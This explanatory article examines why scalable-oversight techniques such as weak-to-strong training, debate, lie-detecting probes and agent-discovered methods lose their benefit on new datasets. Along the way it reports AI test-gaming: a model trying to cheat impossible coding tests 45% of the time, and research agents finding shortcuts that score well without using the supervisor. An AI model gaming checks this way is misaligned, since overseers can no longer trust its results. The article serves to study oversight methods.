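# Why alignment techniques that do well on benchmarks fail on other datasets and tasks

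## What it means for an alignment technique to depend on its dataset

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend. Much of this work relies on people checking what a model produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chat assistants, people rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the answers they rate highly. This works when the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but it works less well when the answer is a million lines of intricate code. A supervision technique is a method for getting correct or well-behaved output from a model when its overseer cannot reliably check that output. For example, two models might argue opposite sides before a judge, or a simple classifier might check a model's internal activations for signs of lying.

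Researchers develop alignment techniques on particular datasets, and several of the best-known ones lose much or all of their benefit on other data. Sometimes this is because the gain never existed outside the test data, and sometimes because the gain was real but depended on some feature of the test that the next task lacks. The score drops in both cases, so the drop alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

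### Testing on tasks with known answers

Supervision techniques are meant for work that has no answer key, so they are hard to test. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues explain in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) that experiments in fields where human experts struggle are impractical, because the experimenters would have no way to measure success. Testing for misbehaviour is also a safety problem, since nobody can safely deploy an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what happens, as Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute write in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). Researchers instead measure something related, such as performance on an honesty test, and then have to judge how much the result tells them about what they care about. Bowkis and colleagues include that judgement among the tasks that people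 get systematically wrong.

Researchers usually deal with the lack of an answer key by choosing a task whose answers somebody does know and withholding those answers from the overseer. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a version of this called "sandwiching". The model is more capable at the task than one group of people and less capable than another, and the experimenter looks for a way to help the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one. In one example, people fluent in both English and French first train a translation model. People who know only one of the languages, and may have a dictionary, then try to match that model's performance by some other process. Comparing their result with the fluent speakers' version shows how close they came.

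*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, turns this idea into a protocol. The non-experts may use any tool, including the untrusted model, but may not use help or written material from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. The long-term aim is a technique that non-experts can apply correctly on the first attempt, because there will be no experts to grade the result on the real task.

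Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler trial of their own. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional exam questions, while chatting with a language model that was often wrong. Participants averaged 57% alone, the model scored at most 66% alone, and together they reached 75%. The trial used an existing answer key instead of experts, whose accuracy the researchers put at about 90% based on a published estimate. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not.

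Later experimenters replaced the non-experts as well. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, used weaker language models as judges to save money and run more experiments. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, made a similar substitution in weak-to-strong training, where a small model labels the examples that train a larger one.

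These substitutions make research cheaper, but they also add accidental features that a technique can depend on. Burns and colleagues warn that weak models may make different sorts of errors from the ones people make. They also raise a worry that is harder to remove by changing the experiment. Today's models are trained on text that already contains plenty of human-level work, so drawing good answers out of them may be artificially easy on any task that people can grade.

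### Task structure

A stand-in task has a subject, such as chemistry or politics, and a task structure, which is everything else about the task. Task structure includes what the overseer can see, the form of the answer, how the labels are balanced, whether a true answer exists, and whether the model talks or acts. Any of these can change while the subject stays the same.

Datasets can differ in what the overseer sees. Kenton and colleagues used two versions of GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. In one, the debating models had an article that explained the answer, but the judge did not. In the other, nobody had an article. The judge in the first version lacks a document, while the judge in the second lacks ability, which no quoted passage can supply.

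The answer format matters partly because it affects how often a guess will be right. In a chess puzzle, a coin toss will be right half the time if the question is whether a given move is the best one, but it is no use if the question is which move is best. Burns and colleagues used both formats, though on different subjects. They converted 22 language datasets into two-way choices and left their chess puzzles open-ended.

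Label balance is the share of examples with each answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for detecting malicious computer commands after training on sets from the same source in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the examples were safe. Some methods work by finding a contrast within the training set, and there is little contrast to find when almost none of the commands are malicious. Real collections of commands are probably closer to 99% safe than to 50%.

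Some questions have no true answer. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rates the accuracy of politicians' statements, so every item in a dataset built from its pages has a verdict. Claims about how a country ought to be governed are also political, but a dataset of them has no such verdicts. A good method should give confident scores to the factual statements and middling scores to the "ought" claims, but researchers can't use a test set of only factual statements to check how it scores the "ought" claims.

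Lastly, a dataset may have the model talk or act. A developer can ask a model in a chat whether a programmer may rig a failing test. Or the developer can give the model the failing test, a code editor and an instruction to make it pass. This is an agentic task, in which the model acts through tools over several steps. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, a rate that nobody could infer from the model's opinions about cheating.

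### Four steps of transfer

The claim that a technique works on new data can mean several things, some much stronger than others. The table lists four, roughly from easiest to hardest, for an imaginary lie detector tuned on a model's answers to quiz questions.

| What is new | What the detector now faces |
|---|---|
| The examples | Fresh questions from the same quiz set |
| The dataset, of the same kind | A quiz by other authors, in the same format |
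| The task structure | Lies over the course of a long sales conversation |
| The model or its scale | The original quiz, put to a much larger model |

New questions from the same quiz are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the tuning data. Another author's quiz and the sales conversation are both out-of-distribution, but the sales conversation is much further from the tuning data.

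Success at one of these steps is weak evidence of success at the next, because each step removes something different that the technique may have relied on. Suppose the lies in the original quiz tend to be longer than the honest answers. Length is then a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right label in one dataset and can be used in its place. Fresh questions from the same quiz contain the same shortcut, so a detector that measures only length will pass. It may also pass on the second quiz, if the people who wrote that quiz also tended to make the lies longer.

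A shortcut that a model learns from one dataset can still work on another with a very different subject. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) used 69 shifts between datasets to study reward models, which predict which of two responses follows an instruction better. A reward model they tuned on Python programming instructions judged US history questions with 84% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. But models trained on ordinary instructions often failed on trickier examples, in which the instruction mentioned a $100 reward for responding in the wrong way. They failed partly because they preferred whichever response read most like predictable internet text. That response was usually the better one for both Python and history, so a model could use this shortcut to do well on both without a general grasp of instruction-following.

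Burns and colleagues set aside about half of their language datasets, along with their largest model, while they developed their methods. This is a good check against tuning to particular language datasets, but every dataset was a two-way choice with roughly equal classes, so the check could not show how the methods would do on other formats. The effect of scale also differed between tasks. With plain weak-to-strong training, larger student models recovered more of what they were capable of on the language tasks but less on chess, so the language results alone would have suggested the wrong trend for chess.

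Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a supervision method that AI agents had tuned on chat data. The method did nearly as well on mathematics as on chat and about half as well on code, but it brought no statistically significant improvement on a much larger model.

### Two measures: PGR and AUROC

"About half as well" needs a unit. For weak-to-strong experiments the usual one is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which Burns and colleagues introduced. It takes three scores on the same test. The weak score belongs to the small supervisor, the student score to the large model trained on that supervisor's labels, and the ceiling to the same large model trained on true labels. Then:

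PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so PGR is 0.6. PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

PGR becomes unstable when its denominator, the gap between the floor and ceiling scores, is small. A chance difference of one point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. Mallen and colleagues used a variant of the measure on a dataset where the floor and ceiling were both 0.64 after rounding, and PGR ranged from about −24 to about 5 depending on the method. A PGR figure therefore means little without the floor and ceiling scores. PGR also requires true labels,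 both to train the ceiling model and to grade all three models, so it can only be used on stand-in tasks.

The common measure for detectors is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen positive example, such as a lie, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative example, such as an honest answer. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.2, the detector ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly. It gets only the lie at 0.4 and the honest answer at 0.5 in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

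An AUROC well below 0.5, the level expected from chance, means the detector's scores track a real pattern but rank the two classes in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would turn an AUROC of 0.2 into 0.8.

Mallen and colleagues built a setting in which dependence on a dataset has a clear meaning. They trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was Bob. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property such as truth from a model's internal activations, on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On questions where the two characters disagree, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the truth perfectly, and 0 means that it follows Bob's mistakes perfectly. A backwards probe can be fixed by flipping its output, but noticing that it is backwards takes labels, which aren't available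 on a new task without an answer key.

AUROC also measures only how well a detector ranks examples. A detector can keep a high AUROC on a new dataset even if its scores all rise and constantly exceed the alarm threshold its makers chose on the old data.

### Overfitted and conditional techniques

A technique is overfitted when its measured gain comes from peculiarities of the data or models it was tuned on. This usually happens through hill-climbing, which means trying many variants of a method and keeping those that raise a chosen score. If a researcher tries 100 variants that all do nothing, and chance moves each score by about two points, the best will typically look about five points better than no method at all. Testing on new examples from the same dataset can reveal that such a gain was luck, but it won't catch a variant that exploits a shortcut in the data, because the new examples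 contain the shortcut too. Catching that requires a held-out dataset, one that wasn't used to train the model or to choose or tune the technique. Researchers can easily break the second condition by accident, because each time they check the true answers during development, they have a chance to tune towards them. Burns and colleagues report that they checked their methods against true labels many times during development, which is why the datasets they set aside matter.

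A conditional technique produces a real gain only when some stated condition holds. Debate between AI systems may be an example. Kenton and colleagues found that a judge who could not see the source article did better with debate than when answering alone, but that results were mixed when nothing was hidden from the judge.

The chat experiment of Bowman and colleagues is a less obvious case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) re-examined its data in *Confirmation bias* and concluded that the participants' own knowledge had probably contributed to the gain. On the MMLU questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This is only weak evidence against the idea that skilful cross-examination produced the gain, because people may talk for longer about harder questions. A participant who answered from memory where possible, and otherwise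 deferred to the model, could have beaten both the model and the unaided humans without overseeing anything. If that is right, the gain was real but depended on people knowing things the model did not, which they will do less often as models become more capable. Recchia and colleagues then ran their own study with questions that lay participants would find difficult, and found no overall advantage for the simple protocol they tested.

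Overfitted techniques and conditional techniques need different fixes. An overfitted variant isn't worth saving, but people can search for techniques better by tuning on more datasets, looking at the answers less often, and running a final test on data nobody has touched. The same changes can do harm when the technique is conditional. For example, a method that helps a great deal when the judge lacks a document, and does nothing otherwise, will look mediocre when its results are averaged over a broad mix of tasks, and someone may discard it. People using a conditional technique need to state the condition it depends on and check that the next task meets it.

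An experiment can distinguish a conditional technique from an overfitted one. Researchers collect new data on the same subject, with and without the suspected condition. If the gain appears only with the condition, the technique is conditional. If the gain is absent even with the condition, overfitting is more likely, and statistical tests can help rule out chance.

Knowing the condition a technique depends on helps only if an overseer can tell whether it holds without having the answers. An overseer can easily see whether the judge lacks a document, but it is harder to tell whether 50% or 99% of a set of unlabelled commands are safe, or whether people still know things that the model does not. Canavan and colleagues warn that where nobody has labels for the real task, an inadequate method can go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically.

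## Weak-to-strong training: a different best method for each kind of task

Weak-to-strong training uses a small model's labels, which are often wrong, to train a much larger model (the student). The student can outperform the small model if it can already do the task and needs the labels only to identify which task to do. Burns and colleagues began this line of work in 2023 with language models built like GPT-4. The largest took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest.

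"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" used three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The second was chess puzzles, where the model reads the game's moves so far and writes the best next move. The third was reward modelling on ChatGPT training data, where the model predicts which of two replies human raters preferred.

In each family, the small supervisor model trained on true labels for one part of the data, then labeled another part for the student. The student's score was its performance gap recovered (PGR), the share it closed of the gap between the supervisor and a fully trained large model.

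### Four training methods

The simplest method is to train the student on the supervisor's labels and do nothing else. On the language datasets, this gave a PGR above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess, PGR was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but most fell well short of what they could do.

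The auxiliary confidence loss changes the number that training tries to make small. Let s be the probability that the student gives to one of the two answers, and w the probability that the supervisor gives to it. Let ŝ be the student's own probability turned into a firm answer: 1 if s is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a prediction fits a target. Then:

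L = (1 − α) · CE(s, w) + α · CE(s, ŝ)

The first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's label, w, as in plain training. The second pulls it towards ŝ, a more confident version of its own current answer, and α sets the balance between them. This is equivalent to training on a blended label, (1 − α)w + αŝ. If the supervisor gives 0.3, the student gives 0.8, which is rounded up to ŝ = 1, and α is 0.5, the blended label is 0.65. Plain training would pull the student towards 0.3, but here it can keep disagreeing with its supervisor.

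Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, which lets the student learn the task from the labels before its own answers count for much. They also set the threshold so that exactly half the examples in each batch came out as 1. This suits their balanced language datasets, in which about half the answers are 1. They say this step is practical only when there are few possible answers, and they report bad results from confidence losses on data where one class is much more common than the other.

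With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Burns and colleagues wrote that the method still did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

In bootstrapping, the small supervisor labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels new data for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate-sized models between supervisor and student, and used fresh chess puzzles at each step. Plain training on chess works across small gaps in size and fails across large ones, so several short steps did better than one long one, especially for larger students. In preliminary trials, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the language datasets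 and none in reward modelling. PGR didn't fall as the size gap grew in those two families, so there was less reason to expect short steps to help.

Before the student receives any labels, generative finetuning trains it to predict the text of the conversations and replies in the reward-modelling data. This text includes both good and bad replies, with no indication of which ones the raters preferred. The method raised PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, even after the researchers gave the fully trained model the same extra training. However, some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from better text than a weak overseer could provide.

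| Method | Language datasets | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Often above 0.5 for the largest students | From about 0 to above 0.4 | About 0.1 |
| Confidence loss | **Nearly 0.8 across the largest gap** | Needs few possible answers | Did not work |
| Bootstrapping | Small gains | **Clear gains, most for large students** | No gain |
| Generative finetuning | Left for future work | Left for future work | **Adds about 0.1 to 0.2** |

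Bold marks the best method that Burns and colleagues found in each family. They reported no results for generative finetuning on the language datasets or chess, so it might help there too. But the confidence loss and bootstrapping each did well in one family and poorly in another.

Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the confidence loss's gain, because the gain held up on GPT-4 and on most of the language datasets that Burns and colleagues had held out. It seems more likely that the loss helps only under certain conditions, which all 22 datasets happened to meet.

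### Error imitation and salience

One such condition is that the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. A student trained on a supervisor's labels may learn to predict those labels, mistakes included. If it did this perfectly, its PGR would be 0. Burns and colleagues found that their students partly did this. With plain training, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, and students much larger than their supervisors often improved early in training and then got worse.

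Finding the best point to stop training requires the true labels. On the language datasets, for large gaps, stopping there would have added about 0.15 to PGR with plain training but only about 0.05 with the confidence loss. This suggests that the confidence loss works partly by limiting imitation. In reward modelling, stopping at the best point would have added only about 0.05 with plain training, so errors picked up late in training can explain only a little of the shortfall there.

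Burns and colleagues' other explanation is salience, meaning how readily the pretrained model already represents the task. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well when prompted with five correctly labelled examples as after full training. Such a student has little to learn from its supervisor except which task to do. The researchers tried generative finetuning to make the reward modelling task similarly salient.

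Training a model on flawed labels can make a task more salient, meaning that the right answers become easier to read from the model's activations. On a subset of the language datasets, a linear probe trained with true labels on the original model's activations reached 72% accuracy. After the model had trained on weak labels, many of which were wrong, the same kind of probe reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fully trained on true labels.

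*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support for salience. The researchers trained models by reinforcement learning with very few problems, with partly wrong rewards, or with rewards derived from the models' own outputs. Alibaba's Qwen models, whose pretraining included a lot of mathematics and science, learned well from these weak signals in both subjects. They did worse on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data, and Meta's Llama models did worse in all three areas. The researchers then trained a Llama model on more mathematical text and worked examples of reasoning, and it began to learn from weak signals too. The worked examples were necessary and the extra text only added to their effect, so familiarity with the subject can't be the whole explanation.

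Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language datasets and reward modelling among their open questions.

### The same accuracy with different mistakes

If imitation matters, two equally accurate supervisors should produce different students when one's mistakes are easier to copy. Burns and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a set of science questions, using simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the features available to the student, so the student could in principle reproduce every mistake. The student hardly improved on its supervisor. In another version, they flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as the first supervisor's. The student became much more accurate than these labels, because random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

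They then fully trained students on several language datasets with other systematic errors in the labels, such as flipped labels on the longest questions or on the questions a well-trained strong model was least sure about. The error rate always matched a real weak model's, but the results varied widely. Students learned the errors on long questions much faster than they learned a real weak model's errors.

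Their most extreme test added one line to each question, which gave the supervisor's verdict on the answer and asked for the student's own. The questions and labels stayed the same, but the student could now easily copy the supervisor. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it lost most of its benefit. The added line didn't change the subject, answer format or label balance, so the method could also fail on a new dataset that matches the old ones in all three.

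This result bears on the first difference that Burns and colleagues list between their experiments and people supervising models more capable than themselves. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say because they train on what people write, whereas today's large models have not been trained to predict small ones. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but that trend may not continue when the supervisors are human.

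The second disanalogy in "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" is that the pretraining data already contains human-level work. The paper tests whether weak-to-strong training can work without this help by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to supervise newer vision models pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 57% of the time and the better student 64%, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.42. So the student doesn't need to have seen the answers in pretraining, at least for image classification.

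Burns and colleagues add that nobody knows how superhuman models will be built, and that such models may generalise quite differently from today's. They also measured only their reward models' accuracy, and did not train an assistant to score highly on them. Such training tends to exploit a reward model's mistakes. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay from the same project, lists this as an important question that the team had not yet studied. It also calls using the technique where nobody can check the answers a "leap of faith", and warns that a superhuman model would probably know when its overseers were taking that leap.

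### A replication with open models

The research group EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with openly available models, using a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama model of 8 billion. It used the 22 datasets from the original work, one of them in two versions, and added two more. It then left out four of these 25 datasets because every model was almost perfect on them. On the remaining 21, students trained with the confidence loss always did better than their supervisors.

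The team also tested several variations:

- They had the student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the new labels.
- They compared plain training with the confidence loss and two relatives of it. One relative used the student's unrounded probabilities in place of firm answers, and the other skipped examples on which the student was already confident.
- They trained probes on the student's activations and used them to answer the questions directly, to remove doubtful labels, or to replace the labels altogether.

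Only the confidence loss showed any sign of a consistent benefit. It did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the evidence was weak. A one-sided test of the average effect gave p = 0.135, and a rank-based test gave p = 0.079. Both tests take the size of the differences into account, so the five shortfalls must have been larger, on the whole, than the 16 gains. A team that tries about ten variants can also expect roughly one to reach p = 0.08 by luck. The main reason to take the confidence loss seriously is that it had already worked for Burns and colleagues.

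EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge about these tasks, which would leave the other methods little to add. The team estimates that the confidence loss also had little effect at this scale in the original results, so the replication doesn't contradict the large gain for GPT-4. But someone who tested the confidence loss only on mid-sized models could reasonably have dropped it. The team concludes that people using weak-to-strong training would need a "validation set", with labels more reliable than unaided human judgement, to check how a model has generalised.

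### Methods since 2025

Some later researchers have kept using the original language datasets. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a classifier to predict which questions the student could already answer. They used the student's answers as labels for those questions, and adjusted versions of the supervisor's labels for the rest. This method beat the alternatives on all three datasets they tried, but these were all language tasks with two possible answers.

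Their results for the confidence loss varied widely within one family. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its PGR was 0.61 on science questions (SciQ) but −0.11 on yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). When they replaced GPT-2 with a better supervisor, with the same student and dataset, PGR on BoolQ rose to 0.33.

Reward models are similarly unstable when the data changes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness and tested them on other sets about the same quality. In one method, SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak model then chooses the label. A student trained this way beat its supervisor by 10 percentage points on one unfamiliar dataset but fell 16 points behind it on the dataset it had trained on. The paper's own method, ANCHOR, penalises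 the student when its internal activations drift too far from where they started. It was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, though in one case the student scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on new data. Burns and colleagues had seen no clear benefit in preliminary trials of several other ways to limit how far training changes the student.

Researchers have tested other methods on newer kinds of task. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and train a larger model on the difference. This avoids copying the small model's general limitations. One larger model initially scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition. Its score fell to about 50% when it imitated a weaker teacher directly, but rose to 63.1% with the new method. All the reported tests use two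 years of the same competition, and the best settings depended on the pairing of teacher and student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports gains on three interactive tasks, including online shopping, when a student model learns from a weaker agent's attempts.

A few projects cover more than one kind of task. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model criticise the strong model's answers instead of labelling them, and reports gains on both reasoning and alignment benchmarks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) uses the difference between two weak models as its training signal, and covers knowledge, reasoning and searching for information with tools.

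*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of tasks, including images, text classification and training a model on preferences. In its experiments, supervisors label unfamiliar data, like a radiologist reading scans from a new machine. Plain training left the student worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 types of photo corruption. The paper's method, RAVEN, trains the student on several supervisors at once and learns how much weight to give each. On unfamiliar data, RAVEN had the best average result for images and the best results for text classification and preference training.

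RAVEN is the best candidate here for a method that works across task families, but the evidence is limited. The researchers had to write a new training objective for the preference tasks, and some gains were small. On medical exam questions with the largest student, for example, PGR was 0.19, against 0.175 for plain training. Most of the supervisors differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, so they may have disagreed less than human experts would.

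Jeon and colleagues also tested the confidence loss, which did worse than plain training in six of seven text comparisons. In three of the seven, however, the gap between supervisor and ceiling was under two percentage points, too small for a reliable PGR. They could not apply the confidence loss to the preference tasks. None of these later projects repeats the original test of one method on language classification, chess and reward modelling. In 2026 Anthropic had AI agents search for better methods.

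## An automated search for supervision methods: near-perfect on chat, uneven elsewhere

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work in parallel for five days to find better methods of weak-to-strong training. The agents thought up methods, wrote the code, trained models and read one another's findings. They reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 on the chat data they tuned on. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four older methods on the same data, and their best PGR was 0.23.

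### How the search worked

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B, a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B, a newer model with 4 billion parameters and no training as an assistant. Wen and colleagues chose this pair because the student was much more capable than the supervisor, the supervisor still did better than guessing, and a training run took less than two hours.

They built three tasks, each with two possible answers. Every task had one test set from the same source as the training data and another from a different or harder source.

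| Task | Training data and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which reply is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two sets of rated replies | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two tests for reward models |
| Mathematics: is the solution right? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a school competition |
| Code: is the program right? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

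The agents tuned their methods only on chat, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had the least success. Wen and colleagues held out mathematics and code, partly because the agents kept finding ways to do well on them without using the supervisor.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no true labels for the training or test data. To score a method, an agent sent its predictions to a remote service, which returned a PGR. The agents shared a forum and a store of code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. In a second run without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few ideas, such as having the student train on its own answers, and reached a PGR just under three times the human one.

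The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, while the two human researchers they were compared with worked for one week. A forum post, *takes on automating alignment*, suggests that people could have beaten the agents if they had run as many experiments. One of the agents' simpler methods makes this plausible. It trains the student on the half of the data the supervisor is most confident about, then on all the data in smaller steps, and it scored 0.68. The researchers had tuned a similar method that trains only on confident labels, and it scored no more than 0.23. Either the second stage matters a great deal, or much of the difference came from the agents trying many more settings.

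The 0.97 is also not a held-out score, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and so were tuning on the test set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. Data that played no part in the search gives better evidence.

### A truth probe and an evolution strategy

One method, which scored 0.93 on chat, exploits the fact that a comparison can be shown in two orders. If reply A is better than reply B, it is still better when B comes first. The method has four steps:

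1. **Find a direction.** Contrast-consistent search, a way to train a probe without labels, looks for a direction in the student's activations that gives opposite answers when the two replies swap places. The program tries every layer of the model and keeps the one that fits best. The probe alone can't show which end of the direction means "better", so the program picks the end that agrees with the supervisor on most examples.
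2. **Weight the examples.** If the probe and the supervisor agree on an example, its weight is the higher of their two confidence levels. If they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and the example gets almost no weight. The student trains briefly on a sample drawn with these weights.
3. **Improve by trial and error.** An evolution strategy makes a small random change to the student's parameters, and also the exact opposite change. It scores both versions and moves the parameters towards the better one. Then it repeats this many times.
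4. **Average.** The program does all this with 16 different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. It shows each finished student every pair in both orders, drops the most extreme outputs and averages the rest.

The score in the third step needs no labels. Let p be the probability that the student gives to reply A when A comes first, and q the probability it gives to A when A comes second. The program averages this quantity over 200 unlabelled examples:

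score = (1 − |p − q|) · |2p − 1|

The first factor rewards consistency and the second confidence. A student with p = 0.9 and q = 0.8 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives 0.9 to whichever reply comes first has p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, so it scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

This trains the student not to favour either position, but the formula doesn't measure quality. A student that always preferred the longer reply, with full confidence, would get a perfect score. The method therefore depends on the student already leaning towards the better replies by the end of the second step. It also needs every question to have a mirror image. A pair of chat replies has an obvious one, but a single program that is either right or wrong does not, though one could ask whether it is correct and then whether it is incorrect.

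### Estimating the supervisor's errors

Another method, which scored 0.78 on chat, assumes that the supervisor makes mistakes and tries to work out when. It first asks the untrained student to compare each pair of replies, for example using three wordings of the question and both orders of the replies. The student answers zero-shot, meaning with no training on the task and no worked examples. The method combines these answers into a first estimate of the probability that reply A is better.

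The method then needs two rates for each comparison: how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. Nobody has the true labels, so the program can't count mistakes. Instead it lets the rates vary with four things it can observe:

- the supervisor's confidence
- the student's average preference
- how much that preference changes between wordings
- whether the student and supervisor agree

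It then chooses the rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.

Bayes' rule combines these rates with the student's first estimate. Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.7, but the supervisor picks B. Suppose also that on comparisons like this one, the supervisor picks B 20% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The probability that A is better is then:

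(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.4

The training label becomes a mild preference for B, whereas plain training would have used the supervisor's own verdict. If the supervisor had been equally likely to pick B in both cases, its label would have provided no information and the probability would have stayed at 0.7.

The student trains on these corrected labels. The method then re-estimates the supervisor's errors from the student's new predictions, and the cycle runs twice. Alternating between estimating hidden labels and refitting a model is called expectation maximisation, or EM.

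Like the confidence loss, the EM method weighs the student's own predictions against its supervisor's labels, but the balance varies by example. It relies on the student's zero-shot answers being informative. Answers close to 50–50 provide little information for correcting the labels, and confidently wrong answers can cause the method to replace good labels with bad ones.

### From chat to mathematics and code

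Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and code. They retuned the settings but did not add or remove any components. The best chat method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's announcement. The code score was still double that of the best human-tuned method. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse.

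Wen and colleagues say the second method failed on code because, like the EM method, it relies heavily on the student's zero-shot answers, which were much weaker on code than on mathematics. If they are right, the method works only when those answers are good enough. The explanation fits the results, but it rests on one success and one failure, and code differs from mathematics in other ways. A better test would compare students with stronger and weaker zero-shot answers on the same code problems.

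An overseer without labels could check part of this condition by testing whether the student's preferences are weak or change with the wording of the question. It could not detect preferences that were consistent but wrong.

This transfer test was fairly demanding because chat, mathematics and code are very different subjects. But every task still involved judging between two answers, and the supervisor and student models stayed the same. Retuning the settings also made the test easier if the researchers chose the new ones by their PGR, which relies on true labels.

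### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues next tried the EM method on a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat replies. The best version they found improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Anthropic's announcement says this trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM method, which scored well below the best result on chat. The trial therefore gives no direct evidence of how the method that scored 0.97 would perform with a large model.

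The subject and the format were the same as in the original search, so neither can explain the failure. Wen and colleagues trace it to the first step of the method, in which Sonnet 4 chose between two replies. Its preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they elicited the model's knowledge poorly. They had asked only for a one-letter answer, A or B, and had not tried letting the model reason first or comparing the probabilities it assigned to the text of each reply.

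That caveat is reasonable, since a model may well judge a difficult comparison better after some reasoning. So nobody yet knows whether the method fails at this scale or only with this way of prompting the model. Both the model and the data had changed, so we can't tell from the trial which of them weakened the signal. Still, somebody had to notice the problem, and fixing it would have required redesigning a step, not just changing settings. Wen and colleagues take the result as a sign that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure specific to the data and models they were developed on.

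Searching with small models may also discard good ideas. Most of the agents' attempts to use reinforcement learning or to teach the student through examples in its prompt failed on models this small. Wen and colleagues think these approaches might work on more capable models.

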